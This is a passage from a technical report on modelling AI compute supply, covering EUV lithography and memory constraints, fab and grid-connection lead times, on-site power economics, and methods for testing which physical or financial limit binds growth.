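AI probably uses around 40 percent of EUV capacity at present. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which accompanies a scenario about Europe's place in AI, puts global AI data centre capacity at about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026, growing 2.2-fold a year, which means adding about 36 gigawatts in 2026. Patel's numbers imply that the EUV machines in use that year could support about 89 gigawatts. AI's true share may be lower, since many of the chips that arrived in 2026 were older designs that need fewer EUV passes than Rubin.

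Switching production lines from phone chips to AI chips is quick, but it can only happen once. If AI's share of production doubled from 40 to 80 percent over three years, that alone would raise AI chip output by 26 percent a year. If the number of machines also grew by about 20 percent a year, output would grow by 51 percent a year until the share stopped rising, and by 20 percent a year after that. A modeller who extrapolated the growth rate from those three years would badly overestimate later supply.

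Memory is the clearest case. Patel estimates that consumer devices use more than half of the world's memory. Because high-bandwidth memory takes about four times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary memory, phone and PC makers have to give up about four gigabytes for AI companies to gain one. Patel's firm expected phone sales to fall from about 1.1 billion a year to 800 million in 2026 and 500 to 600 million in 2027 as memory prices rose. Even that drop would free less memory than it might appear to, because the lost sales would mostly be of cheap phones with little memory.

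Patel is inconsistent about how much more capacity can be taken from phones and PCs. Early in the interview, he says that none is left to take, since Nvidia is already the largest customer of both TSMC and SK Hynix. But his later forecast for phone sales implies that a good deal of memory is still available. The early statement may be more accurate for processors than for memory.

### Two forecasts of installed capacity

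In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, published *Compute Forecast*, a detailed supply forecast. Dean (2025) expected the world's AI computing power to grow 2.25-fold a year until the end of 2027, with better chips contributing a factor of 1.35 and a larger volume of chips a factor of 1.65.

Dean expected packaging and high-bandwidth memory to be the scarce stages. Suppliers of both had expanded capacity 2.5-fold in 2024 and planned to expand it about 1.6-fold a year after that. Dean thought they would beat those plans and double their raw capacity each year, but that more complicated products would offset a factor of 1.2 of that growth.

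Dean thought processor wafers were plentiful. AI chips had used at most 3 percent of TSMC's 5- and 3-nanometre capacity in 2023, and Dean didn't expect them to use more than about 40 percent by 2027. After that, Dean expected wafer supply to slow growth in chip volume from 1.65-fold to about 1.25-fold a year.

Wafers seem to have become scarce sooner. Patel pieced together from supply chain data that Google asked TSMC for more capacity in late 2025 and heard that it might get 5 to 10 percent more for 2026. Most of the 3-nanometre supply was going to Nvidia. AI companies were already short of the wafers they needed most, though this doesn't prove Dean's 40 percent wrong, because that figure also covered the 5-nanometre lines.

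Dean's forecast of power use was also wrong. Dean predicted 18 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, close to the 20 million that Epoch AI counts as sold, but put the power they would need at 15 gigawatts, half of Europe 2031's figure for almost the same date. Europe 2031 may count data centre capacity that is not yet full of chips, or more cooling and other overhead. A modeller who takes the number of chips from Dean and the power from Europe 2031 will get power per chip wrong by a factor of about two.

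Europe 2031 estimates that installed capacity will reach about 370 gigawatts by 2031, with annual growth slowing from 2.2-fold to 1.25-fold, mainly because of the limited supply of EUV machines. It reports that the AI Futures Project's 2025 estimate was 435 gigawatts by 2030, and that the group's forthcoming work also projects slower growth.

The figure of 435 gigawatts is hard to explain using Dean's numbers. With 62 gigawatts in place at the end of 2027, the stock would have to grow 1.9-fold a year to reach 435 by the end of 2030. Dean expected yearly production to grow only 1.25-fold once wafers became scarce. At that rate, if the power drawn by a chip of a given size stayed the same, the total at the end of 2030 would be about 220 gigawatts.

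Europe 2031 checks its forecast of 373 gigawatts by adding up everything that EUV machines could produce from 2026 to 2031. With Patel's figure of 700 machines, the total is 780 to 870 gigawatts, or 390 to 430 if AI receives half. The forecast fits under this limit more easily than the paper suggests, because 30 of the 373 gigawatts already existed.

But supply can be sufficient over six years in total and still fall short in the middle years, because machine time unused in 2026 can't be saved for 2028. If growth slows evenly from 2.2-fold to 1.25-fold over five years, 30 gigawatts grows to about 376, almost exactly the forecast. The next table shows the share of Patel's machines that this path would need, before counting replacements.

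| Year | Capacity added (GW) | Share of EUV machines needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 36 | 41% |
| 2027 | 60 | 55% |
| 2028 | 83 | 62% |
| 2029 | 92 | 58% |
| 2030 | 75 | 40% |

On this path AI needs well over half of the machines in 2028, so the forecast fails its own 50 percent test for three years. The forecast is feasible if growth slows faster at first and the 373 gigawatts arrive a year later, at the end of 2031, because AI's share can then stay below half throughout.

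The last row is also odd because additions fall in 2030 while the number of machines keeps growing, so lithography can't be what slows growth to 25 percent. If AI kept the 62 percent share it had in 2028, the stock could grow by about 39 percent in 2030. Growth of only 25 percent would require weaker demand or some other bottleneck.

### How long new capacity takes

The best data on building times come from *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey 2021), which covers 635 fabs built on new sites between 1990 and 2020. On average, they took 682 days, or 1.9 years, from the start of construction to the start of production. Regional averages range from 584 days in Japan to 781 in Southeast Asia, or 1.6 to 2.1 years (GATE gives the top of the range as 2.2). In the United States, the average rose from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 in the 2010s.

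Large fabs didn't take much longer to build. Those able to process at least 100,000 wafers a month took between 655 and 731 days on average, depending on the region. Large fabs in Japan took 14 percent longer than the average for all fabs, but those in China took 7 percent less time. The sample of large fabs is small, but it gives little support to a model in which construction time rises steeply with plant size.

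VerWey's figures exclude the time needed for permits and design. Including both, Semiconductor Digest reports 38 months for the United States and 34 for Europe, compared with about 20 for one very large fab in Taiwan. VerWey's sample of 635 fabs also excludes extensions to existing plants, which TSMC and Samsung often build and which presumably take less time.

Evidence on delivery times for lithography machines is less direct. In a July interview published by the company, ASML (2026) said that it had nearly all the EUV orders it needed for 2027 and a large number for 2028. A chipmaker ordering a machine that month would probably have waited 18 months or more. That wait reflects the length of the queue, and ASML may need less time to build a machine. After delivery, engineers spend months reassembling and testing the machine.

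Patel thinks cleanroom space is the main obstacle to chip supply in 2026 and 2027, and that EUV machines will be from around 2028. Memory makers have the worst shortage of space. In April they told ASML that they had sold out for 2026 and that shortages would last beyond it. Patel doesn't expect their new plants to make much difference until late 2027 or 2028. Some have found faster ways to get space, such as Micron's purchase of a fab in Taiwan from a maker of older chips. By July, memory makers were planning several very large plants, to open in phases, and ASML expected its sales to them to rise by more than 75 percent in 2026, and its sales to makers of advanced processors by about 25 percent.

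These figures give a modeller rough starting values for each stage.

| Stage | Lead time | Yearly growth in capacity |
|---|---|---|
| EUV machine production | 18 months or more in the queue | 30% for 2027, perhaps the same for 2028 (ASML) |
| Processor fabs | 1.6–2.1 years, plus permits and design | 15–25% (Dean) |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 2 years for a new fab | 65% (Dean), including lines taken from other memory |
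| Advanced packaging | shorter than for fabs | 65% (Dean) |

### Caution as a limit

Suppliers sometimes expand slowly because they choose to. Memory makers lost money in 2023 and stopped building new fabs. By Patel's account, about a year passed before AI's growing need for memory showed up in prices, and another three to six months before construction began. Construction takes about two years, so the new supply arrives more than three years after demand rose.

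ASML made a similar mistake with immersion machines, an older type that chipmakers use alongside EUV. During 2025 it expected demand for them to be much lower, but demand turned out to be strong. ASML said its output got off to "a slow start" in early 2026, and it expected to deliver only about as many machines that year as in 2025.

Caution can be rational for each firm. Suppose a unit of capacity costs 60 to build and earns 100 over its life if the boom continues, but nothing if it ends. If the owner thinks both outcomes are equally likely, the expected income is 50, so the owner doesn't build. Now suppose a customer pays a deposit of 20, which counts towards the price and is kept by the owner if the customer cancels. Expected income rises to 60 (half of 100 plus half of 20), and the owner breaks even. The deposit raises the ceiling without any physical change, by moving part of the risk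 to an AI company that is more confident about demand.

Suppliers' caution also compounds along the chain. Patel says each supplier tends to build a little less than its customers ask for. If AI companies want 100 units, and each of four successive suppliers plans for 10 percent less than its customer does, the last plans for about 66.

Paying early doesn't always increase supply. Nvidia secured much of TSMC's 3-nanometre capacity by placing non-cancellable orders well before Google and Amazon did. For wafers that TSMC could already make, these orders mostly changed who received them. Customers expand supply only if they commit early enough for the supplier to build new capacity. In a model, a deposit for next year's chips should therefore change a company's share of output, while a deposit for chips three years away should change total output.

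Longer commitments seem to be having that effect. ASML says chipmakers have signed long-term agreements with their own customers and are now willing to order machines further ahead. Between April and July, it raised its planned EUV output for 2027 from at least 80 machines to about 85. Dassen described the higher figure as a balance between demand and supply. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said both 30 percent increases would fit in the company's existing cleanrooms, so at least part of the earlier ceiling must have come from ASML's view of demand.

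Physical limits may matter more from now on. Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026) reports that by October ASML no longer expected its planned supply for 2027 and 2028 to fully meet demand, and was looking for ways to increase it further. Some customers were interested in ordering for 2029 and 2030. ASML had begun building a second large campus in Eindhoven in September, but it also depends on suppliers such as Zeiss, which makes the mirrors. Patel guesses that fewer than a thousand people at Zeiss do this work, and nobody can train more of them quickly.

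Money is available for that expansion if someone commits it. The 3.5 machines needed to make a gigawatt of hardware a year cost about $1.2 billion, while a gigawatt data centre and its contents cost about $50 billion. Since the machines last ten years, they account for about a quarter of 1 percent of the cost of the data centres they supply. Doubling their price would barely raise AI companies' costs. Dassen said that strong demand gives ASML more freedom to raise prices, but that the effect will take time because customers order so far ahead.

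A modeller can represent all this by letting a stage add the smaller of what its suppliers can physically deliver and what its owners expect to sell or have already sold. For EUV machines, Patel's March path, in which deliveries grow by about 9 percent a year, is a reasonable cautious case. ASML's 30 percent suits a case in which customers commit years ahead.

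## Representing grid connections and power equipment

A large data centre takes 12 to 18 months to build, but connecting it to the grid can take years. Developers who can't wait may generate their own power, which costs more. A model therefore has to treat electricity as a delay for some sites and an extra cost for others, and limit how many developers can generate their own power.

### What a data centre waits for

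A developer first asks the local utility or grid operator for a connection. Engineers then do a connection study, simulating the network with the new site attached to find out which lines and substations would overload. The grid upgrades follow, along with the transformers that lower the voltage for the site and the switchgear that cuts off a faulty circuit. The region also needs enough power plants to meet demand at the busiest hours.

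Equipment is scarce at several of these steps. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* reports that makers of grid transformers and high-voltage circuit breakers often have backlogs of several years, and that buyers of gas turbines wait four to seven years.

Some steps can run side by side, so adding up their lead times overstates the wait. A reasonable first version is

wait = study + the longest of (upgrades, equipment, new generation, construction)

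Suppose the study takes one year, grid upgrades take two, transformer delivery takes three and construction takes one and a half, and the site needs no new generation. If the last three all start when the study ends, the wait is four years. Halving the study time cuts six months from the wait, but speeding up the upgrades makes no difference. If the developer orders transformers when the study begins, the wait falls to three years, but the developer risks paying for transformers that the site never uses.

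New generation may take the longest to add in the region run by PJM, the grid operator for 13 eastern states and Washington, DC. PJM forecasts that peak demand will grow by 32 gigawatts between 2024 and 2030, with data centres responsible for 30 of them (US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act*, 2026). Through auctions, PJM pays power plants in advance to be available in a given year. The July 2026 auction for 2028–29 attracted only about 525 megawatts of new resources (Crosier, Onghai and Sircar, *AI for AI*, 2026), while PJM's demand forecast for that year had risen by about 2 gigawatts.

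### Two different queues

An interconnection queue is the list of projects waiting for permission and equipment to connect to the grid. Power plants and large electricity users have separate queues, and news reports often give the waiting times for power plants.

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory compiles the standard US figures on grid connection queues for power plants. According to its July 2026 edition, as summarised by the American Public Power Association, 2,061 gigawatts of generation and storage were waiting for a connection at the end of 2025, down from nearly 2,600 two years earlier. The median project takes well over three years to get a connection agreement and more than five to start operating. Of the capacity for which developers requested connections between 2000 and 2020, 13 percent was running by the end of 2025, and developers had withdrawn 75 percent.

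Nothing as thorough exists for large users. The investment firm Generate Capital reports that ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, was tracking about 226 gigawatts of connection requests from large users, up from 63 in December 2024. Data centres made up 73 percent of the requests.

Speed-to-Power uses the power-plant queue to estimate how long a data centre would wait, and acknowledges that the two connection processes may differ. A new plant feeds power into the network and a data centre draws it out, so they can need different upgrades, and the estimate could be too long or too short. A modeller who uses the five-year figure for data centres should also try two or three years.

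### Modelling the queue

The basic equation resembles the order backlog described earlier, with withdrawals added:

change in queue = arrivals − (w + c) × queue

Here w is the share of the queue that withdraws each year and c is the share that gets built.

Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026) gives enough data to estimate w and c for US power plants. In the first half of 2026, developers added 224 gigawatts of requests and withdrew 245. The queue ended June at 1,919 gigawatts, 3.5 percent smaller than in January, which implies that it started at about 1,989. Additions and withdrawals account for 21 gigawatts of the decline. The other 49 presumably left the queue mostly because plants opened. Doubling the withdrawals and these 49 gigawatts to get yearly figures, then dividing each by the average queue, gives a w of about 25 percent and a c of about 5 percent.

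At these rates, one sixth of requested capacity eventually gets built, close to the historical 13 percent. The present queue of 1,919 gigawatts would therefore yield about 320 gigawatts. If arrivals held steady at 448 gigawatts a year, the queue would shrink towards 448/0.30, or about 1,490 gigawatts. Dividing today's queue by yearly completions gives nearly 20 years, which overstates the wait because most projects leave without connecting.

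The equation is less accurate about timing. It implies that projects spend an average of 3.3 years in the queue whether they succeed or withdraw, but successful plants take over five. Splitting the queue into a study stage and a construction stage would help. The construction stage needs its own withdrawal rate because more than 40 percent of capacity has historically withdrawn even after signing a connection agreement.

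A constant c also gives unrealistic results when requests multiply. If developers filed every request twice, completions in this model would eventually double from 75 to 149 gigawatts a year, even if no one built another substation. A better rule sets completions to the smaller of c × queue and the amount that crews and equipment can connect in a year.

### Why requests overstate future capacity

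Suppose each company wants to build a one-gigawatt campus and applies in four regions to see which can connect it first. If half of these companies then fail to raise the money, developers will have requested eight gigawatts for every gigawatt they build.

The Texas figures suggest overstatement of roughly this kind. Data centres requested about 165 gigawatts, while the state's record demand from all users is 91 gigawatts. ERCOT's 2025 forecast, which Crosier and colleagues cite, had data centres and cryptocurrency mines adding 33 gigawatts by 2031, a fifth of those requests. More recent projections put the state's peak at 175 gigawatts by 2032, so official forecasts seem to be discounting requests less. It isn't clear that the projects have become more likely to be built, since 57 percent of the Texas requests for 2030 still had no study submitted.

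Duplicate requests cause a further problem in regional models. A company that applies in four regions for a single campus drops the other three applications when one succeeds, so each region gets either the whole campus or nothing. A fixed withdrawal rate gives the right national total but makes regional forecasts look far too certain.

Speculative requests can also delay serious ones. If engineers can study 100 gigawatts of requests a year and a fifth of the queue is serious, they clear 20 gigawatts of serious projects. If half of the speculative requests disappear, the serious share rises to a third, and engineers clear 33 gigawatts. A shorter queue increases connections only where studies are the bottleneck, not where transformers are.

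### The 2026 rules for large users

In June 2026, FERC told six grid operators to justify their rules for large users or propose new ones. In its order to PJM, FERC suggested defining a large user as a new commercial or industrial customer that has a peak demand of at least 50 megawatts at one site, connects at more than 69 kilovolts, and does not share its connection with a power plant. ERCOT, which runs a largely separate grid, received no such order.

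All six operators filed proposals in mid-November. *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (Howland, 2026) reports that PJM wants to study new power plants and new large users together in a one-year review. Siting the two close together can reduce the upgrades that either would need alone. But Miller (2026) argues in *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions* that the joint queue would slow both down. Miller works for an association of corporate energy buyers, whose members would have to use the queue.

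MISO, the Midwestern grid operator, had already proposed a faster study, according to *MISO proposes fast-track large load, generation study process* (Howland, 2026). It would take 120 days and cover users above 200 megawatts that come with new generation in the same zone, usually the same state.

Other proposals make speculation more expensive. *Six Grid Operators Answered FERC on Data Centers. Now Comes the Bill* (Gayed, 2026), an investor newsletter, reports that MISO wants a non-refundable application fee of $250,000. At the rental prices discussed below, a gigawatt of computing is worth about $1.3 billion a month, so a duplicate application is worth the fee if it has a one-in-5,000 chance of getting power a month earlier. MISO would also require customers to pay for grid upgrades even if they never build the site, which probably matters more than the fee.

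Several operators also offer earlier service to customers who agree to switch off when power is short. A data centre that switches off for 100 hours a year loses about 1 percent of its output, which is little to give up for connecting a year sooner. But the terms can be harsh. Under PJM's proposal, as Gayed describes it, customers must cut their use within five minutes of a request. A customer that fails to do so is suspended for 120 days, and loses the service after a second failure.

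FERC may not approve all of the November proposals. In October it rejected most of an earlier PJM plan to curtail large users who had no matching new generation, finding that the plan intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). A modeller can treat the November proposals as a shorter study from 2027 onwards, but should also run a case in which nothing changes.

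### What a month of lost computing is worth

*Speed-to-Power* (published in November 2026) prices delay directly. It values an hour of an Nvidia H100 at $2.40, the market rental rate, on the grounds that an owner who can't earn that much should rent the chip out. A data centre with 100,000 of them, designed for a peak of about 131 megawatts, loses

100,000 × 730 hours × $2.40 ≈ $175 million a month

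That is nearly 6 percent of the chips' price. The study spreads this amount over the electricity supplied and includes it in the cost of each power source. It compares a grid connection with three off-grid options: a gas plant with diesel backup, solar panels and batteries with the power converted to alternating current (AC), and solar panels and batteries with the power kept as direct current (DC), which chips use. The DC version is 18 percent cheaper on average than the AC version because it needs no inverters and loses less energy.

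| Power source | Time until power arrives | Cheapest in this share of US locations | Same, if gas takes 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| DC solar and batteries | 2 years | 85% | 56% |
| Gas with diesel backup | about 4 years | almost none | 35% |
| Grid connection | 2.5–5 years | 15% | 9% |

Grid power would usually be the better choice if delay didn't matter. In the study's West Texas example, DC solar costs 27 cents per kilowatt-hour, while industrial users in Houston pay 5.5 cents for grid power. Each chip, with its share of the server and cooling, draws about a kilowatt, so the extra 21.5 cents is only 9 percent of what the chip earns in an hour. Over 25 years, discounted at the study's 7 percent, the extra cost equals the earnings lost in a delay of about 12 months. Solar takes two years to build, so at these prices it is the better choice if a grid connection would take more than about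 three years.

This calculation counts the full rental price as a loss for every idle hour, as if the company had already bought the chips. A company that knows its site won't have power can wait to buy them. With the 10 percent interest and 30 percent depreciation used earlier, holding a $30,000 chip costs about $1.37 an hour. Waiting avoids that cost, so the company loses only $1.03 per chip for each hour of delay. This raises the break-even grid wait in the Texas example from about three years to about four and a half.

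The difference could change the study's main result. By the study's calculation, solar is the better choice in the median location if an hour on a chip is worth more than $1.61. At $1.03, the grid would be the better choice in more than half of the country. The full $2.40 is right if the chips are already in a warehouse, or if a company that postpones its order loses its place in the supplier's queue. It may be too low for a developer of leading AI models, or for newer chips that do more work with the same power.

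The 85 percent is also a share of locations on a map, and nobody plans a data centre at most of them. The solar sites need hundreds to thousands of acres, and some of the DC equipment isn't yet sold in large quantities. However, the study also leaves out the grid upgrades that a large user may trigger, so it understates the cost of using the grid.

### Generating power on site

On-site power lets a firm avoid some of the wait for a grid connection by paying more for energy, so a model can treat that part of the wait as an adjustment cost. For each site, the firm can choose the power source that minimizes the sum of energy cost and the value of computing lost to delay. When computing becomes more valuable, more sites leave the grid queue for on-site power, and the average cost of power rises.

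Developers already seem to be choosing to generate their own power, at least in their announced plans. The energy data firm Currence tracks 777 announced data centres of more than 50 megawatts. *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026) reports that fewer than a tenth of them are planned to rely wholly or partly on their own generation, but that these account for nearly half of the capacity. The average project with its own generation is therefore about nine times as large as the average project without it.

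A firm that uses gas power to avoid waiting for a utility may have to wait for a turbine manufacturer instead when turbines are scarce. In the study's standard case, gas takes four years, including a fairly optimistic three-year wait for the turbine. That is hardly faster than the grid, and gas is the cheapest source in almost no locations. If gas took one year less, it would be the cheapest in a third of them.

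Data centres also compete with utilities for those turbines. Gas capacity in the power-plant queue rose by 86 percent in 2025 to 253 gigawatts. Many of these requests will not lead to a finished plant, but those that do will need the same turbines. Companies can rent turbines or take over retired power plants for a while, but the supply of both is limited.

A model needs a limit on how many gas turbines data centres can get each year, with a lead time of four to seven years for new orders. Solar and batteries need a separate limit and a shorter lead time. If the model includes the higher price of on-site power but not these limits, electricity can never hold back growth for long.

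### Paying for power plants to arrive sooner

Developers who stay on the grid depend on someone else to build power plants. Crosier and colleagues model an investor who can pay to speed up construction in a market based on Texas. The investor can't choose the date when a plant opens, only the average number of plants finished per year, λ. The cost of a higher λ is

C(λ) = λ^β/β + ρλ

where β is greater than 1, so that speed becomes steadily more expensive, and ρ is the basic cost of starting. With β = 2 and ρ = 0, doubling the number of plants per year quadruples the total cost. The investor chooses

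λ = (V − ρ)^(1/(β − 1))

where V is the extra future revenue from one more plant. This is the power-law investment rule from the theory of Tobin's q, with V in the place of q and ρ in the place of the purchase price. If V is 10 in the paper's units and β is 2, the investor aims for ten plants a year when ρ is 0 and six when it is 4. If β is 3 and ρ is 0, the answer is about three.

V can be small even when electricity is scarce, because each new plant lowers the price of all the power the investor already sells. In the simulations, data centres add 6 gigawatts of demand a year and other demand grows by 3 percent, yet investment falls towards zero. The wholesale price of electricity rises from $30 to between $46 and $49 per megawatt-hour over six years.

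These prices depend heavily on two assumptions. The first is that the investor owns every power plant in the market, so it bears the whole loss when prices fall. A real company with a twentieth of the capacity would bear a twentieth of the loss. The second is that revenue after year six doesn't count, so a plant that opens in year five has one year to pay for itself.

In another of the paper's simulations, plants of each type arrive at about their 2015–2025 pace, or 5.8 gigawatts a year in total, and the average price in year six is only about $33. The paper's demand curves imply that at a price of $46 to $49, the investor adds roughly 3 to 10 gigawatts in six years, compared with about 35 at the historical pace.

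A compute model can use the paper's cost function but needs different cost parameters, because the paper's are illustrative. A planner like the one in GATE would count a fall in electricity prices as a transfer from power companies to their customers, so it would build much more than a single owner would. In a market with many competing generators, actual investment is probably closer to the planner's choice than to the single owner's.

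### Was half of 2026's capacity late?

In July 2026, Currence estimated that 30 to 50 percent of the large data centre capacity due that year would probably be late. It counted about 16 gigawatts scheduled for 2026, of which only 5 were under construction and the other 11 showed no visible progress.

If a data centre takes 12 to 18 months to build, a site that isn't under construction in July can't open by December. By those numbers, about 69 percent of the capacity should be late, which is more than in the headline. Either Currence expects some sites to be built unusually quickly, or its data omit some construction that is under way.

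Late here means not running by the end of the year, so a campus that opens the following January counts the same as one that nobody ever builds, although a model should treat them very differently. Suppose 40 percent of each year's planned additions arrive exactly a year late, and plans grow 2.2-fold a year. Actual additions are then 78 percent of planned ones but still grow 2.2-fold a year, so the whole path shifts by less than four months. If developers instead abandon that 40 percent, additions fall to 60 percent of the plan.

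Delays were on a similar scale in 2025, when more than a quarter of the capacity expected that year missed its completion date and developers quietly postponed another 10 percent of projects. AI computing capacity still grew rapidly. The estimate for 2026 reflects how developers announce projects more than it reflects a sudden failure of the grid.

Nothing since July settles the question. The rules filed in November come too late to help a project due in 2026, and the continued growth in chip sales doesn't show where the chips are or whether they have power. A proper check would go through the 16 gigawatts site by site in January 2027 and record how much was running, under construction or dropped.

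### Power or chips?

Observers disagree about whether electricity or chipmaking capacity was scarcer in 2026. Crosier and colleagues describe the grid as an increasing constraint on AI, and Currence lists electricity as a primary obstacle for new sites. But Patel thinks the main obstacle was cleanroom space at the chipmakers.

Late projects are weak evidence of a power shortage. Currence also blames local opposition and a lack of skilled builders for delays, and a site where construction hasn't started may lack a customer. Strong demand for chips doesn't prove that chips are the limiting factor either, since companies could be stockpiling them for sites that have no electricity yet.

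If power is a tighter limit than chip supply, the time between a chip's delivery and its first use should lengthen, whereas a tighter limit on chips should leave finished buildings with working power connections partly empty. Public data don't show whether either is happening. Epoch AI's estimate of how many chips were running at the end of 2025 relies on an assumed installation time.

Chip supply was probably a tighter limit than power worldwide. Companies kept competing for scarce memory and processors, which they would have little reason to do for long if they couldn't power them. They could also get around slow grid connections by paying more for power, at a cost of perhaps a tenth of the income from the chips, but a comparable payment couldn't get them memory that hadn't been made.

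In some places, power was clearly the harder problem, and it could become so more widely. Europe 2031 forecasts that yearly additions will more than double between 2026 and 2028, but a gas turbine ordered in late 2026 with a four-year wait would not arrive until late 2030. A model should give each region its own power limit and let chips move between regions. A single national limit would let spare connections in one state hide a shortage in another. If chips couldn't move, a full grid in Virginia would leave some idle that could run in Texas.

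## Testing whether physical or financial limits bind

A model with separate limits for finance, chips and power can show which of them holds growth back, but only if the modeller loosens them together as well as one at a time. Loosening one limit often raises growth only a little because another limit soon binds. In the example below, removing either the chip limit or the power limit alone increases total construction over five years by 4 or 5 percent, while removing both increases it by 70 percent.

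### Running the test

To compare the limits, the modeller must first express them in a common unit, such as gigawatts of usable hardware added per year. The financial limit in gigawatts is the money available each year divided by the cost of a gigawatt. *Tracking Trillions*, a Goldman Sachs analysis (Lee and Greenbaum, 2026), assumes $80,500 for each of Nvidia's Rubin processors (including its share of the server), 3 kilowatts per processor, $15 million per megawatt of data centre and $2,500 per kilowatt of new power supply. On those figures, a gigawatt of processors costs about $27 billion, or about $45 billion with the building and the power supply. A spending cap of $900 billion a year would then limit additions to about 20 gigawatts a year.

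The modeller first runs the model with every limit in place and records which one binds each year and how much slack the others have. The modeller then removes every combination of limits, one combination per run, while holding demand and technology fixed. This takes eight runs in total for three limits and 32 for five.

In this invented example, finance limits new capacity to 20 gigawatts in the first year, and that limit grows 1.5-fold annually. The chip supply limit starts at 18 gigawatts and grows 1.3-fold, and the power limit starts at 22 and grows 1.2-fold. Each year, builders add as much capacity as the lowest limit allows.

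| Year | Finance (GW) | Chips (GW) | Power (GW) | Added (GW) | Binding limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 18 | 22 | 18 | Chips |
| 2 | 30 | 23.4 | 26.4 | 23.4 | Chips |
| 3 | 45 | 30.4 | 31.7 | 30.4 | Chips |
| 4 | 67.5 | 39.5 | 38.0 | 38.0 | Power |
| 5 | 101.3 | 51.4 | 45.6 | 45.6 | Power |

The five years add up to about 155 gigawatts. The next table shows what happens when the modeller removes limits.

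| Limits removed | Five-year total (GW) | Gain (GW) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 155 | – |
| Finance | 155 | 0 |
| Chips | 162 | 6 |
| Power | 163 | 7 |
| Finance and chips | 164 | 8 |
| Finance and power | 163 | 7 |
| Chips and power | 264 | 108 |
| All three | no limit | no limit |

Increasing the chip supply by more than 13 percent adds nothing here, because power or finance then becomes the binding limit. The same is true of power. But increasing both by 25 percent already adds 36 gigawatts.

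Many modellers test sensitivity by changing one parameter at a time and ranking the results. In this example, that method would put the combined effect of chips and power at about 14 gigawatts, an eighth of the true 108, and the effect of finance at zero, even though finance determines the whole outcome once the other two limits are removed. There is also no natural way to divide the 108 gigawatts between chips and power, because the split depends on which limit the modeller removes first. If it is the chip limit, chips account for 6 gigawatts and power for 102. If it is the power limit, power accounts for 7 and chips for 101.

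Varying all the parameters at random helps only if someone looks at the unusual runs. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, the online version of Davidson's model, includes a parameter ranking that Epoch AI calls superficial and a summary of 10,000 random samples. Suppose chips and power in the example each had an independent 10 percent chance of being unlimited. Both would be unlimited in only about 100 of 10,000 runs. Those runs would reach 264 gigawatts and the rest would stay between 155 and 163, so the median would not reveal the effect of removing both limits.

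The example also assumes that unused capacity is lost at the end of each year. That is true of machine time in a chip plant, but a grid connection remains available the next year. About 8 gigawatts of power go unused over the first three years. If developers can fill those sites later, the power limit never binds, and the total rises to 163 gigawatts. Removing the chip limit alone then adds only 1 gigawatt and removing the power limit alone adds nothing, but removing both still adds 101.

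### Shadow prices

The shadow price of a limit is the gain from loosening it by one unit. In year one of the example, one more gigawatt of chips adds a gigawatt of usable hardware, while more power or finance adds nothing. If a gigawatt costs $45 billion and is worth $60 billion once it runs, the shadow price of chip supply that year is $15 billion per gigawatt. That price falls to zero after two extra gigawatts of chips, when finance starts to bind.

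Most optimisation software reports shadow prices automatically, which saves many runs. But shadow prices measure the effect of small changes to each limit, so, like one-at-a-time tests, they don't show the large gain from relaxing limits together. An extra gigawatt of yearly chip capacity that grows with the rest of the industry adds 3.6 gigawatts over the five years, and so does an extra gigawatt of power. Both together add 7.8 gigawatts, only slightly more than the 7.2 from summing the separate gains.

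The ranking also depends on whether the modeller counts hardware installed by the end of year five or total computing over the five years. Removing the power limit adds slightly more hardware by the end of year five than removing the chip limit, but it adds that hardware in the last two years, while removing the chip limit adds hardware in the first three. If additions arrive at the start of each year and nothing wears out, removing the chip limit yields about 26 extra gigawatt-years of computing, and removing the power limit only 9. A model in which early computing speeds up automation should use total computing or, better still, the value of the output.

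Time also has a shadow price. Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* estimates that a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt US data centre over $500 million across its life, or more than 5 percent of its total value. The Speed-to-Power study's figure for lost rental income is much higher. It works out to about $1.6 billion a year for a site of that size, but it assumes that the owner has already bought the chips.

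The shadow price of a limit differs from the shadow price of installed hardware. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), a growth model with separate stocks of ordinary and AI capital, derives the second kind, which is marginal q. In a model with both an adjustment cost and a ceiling, the two are related by

q = marginal cost of expansion + shadow price of the ceiling

with everything measured relative to the base price of hardware. Suppose q is 2.5, the ceiling holds expansion at 60 percent a year, and the adjustment cost is quadratic with a = 0.5. The marginal cost is 1.3, so the shadow price of the ceiling is 1.2. Firms would pay up to 1.2 times the base price of a unit for the right to install one more.

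### Counting one bottleneck twice

A modeller can represent the time it takes to build chip plants as a steep adjustment cost, a delay or a ceiling on output, but using two of these for the same plants counts the construction time twice. GATE's default cost function already reflects that time, so anyone who adds a ceiling on chip output to GATE has to recalibrate the cost function.

The error can be large. If the chip figures in the example are delivery forecasts, they already reflect building time. A modeller who then adds a two-year delay between order and delivery moves the whole chip path back two years, and the five-year total falls from 155 gigawatts to 96.

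Double counting can also make the wrong limit appear to bind. Suppose the modeller keeps the chip ceiling and also doubles the price of hardware to represent the difficulty of making chips quickly. A gigawatt then costs $72 billion instead of $45 billion, and the $900 billion budget buys 12.5 gigawatts instead of 20. Finance now binds for the first three years and power for the last two. The total falls to 143, and removing the chip ceiling does not raise it. The modeller would conclude that the sector needs more money, although the only change was to count chip scarcity twice.

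A simple way to avoid double counting is to list each real bottleneck with the one equation that represents it. A model can include both a ceiling for chip plants and an adjustment cost for installation crews' overtime, because these are different bottlenecks. But a cost function fitted to chip prices during a shortage already includes the shadow price of the ceiling, so using both would count the same limit twice.

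### What GATE's simulations test

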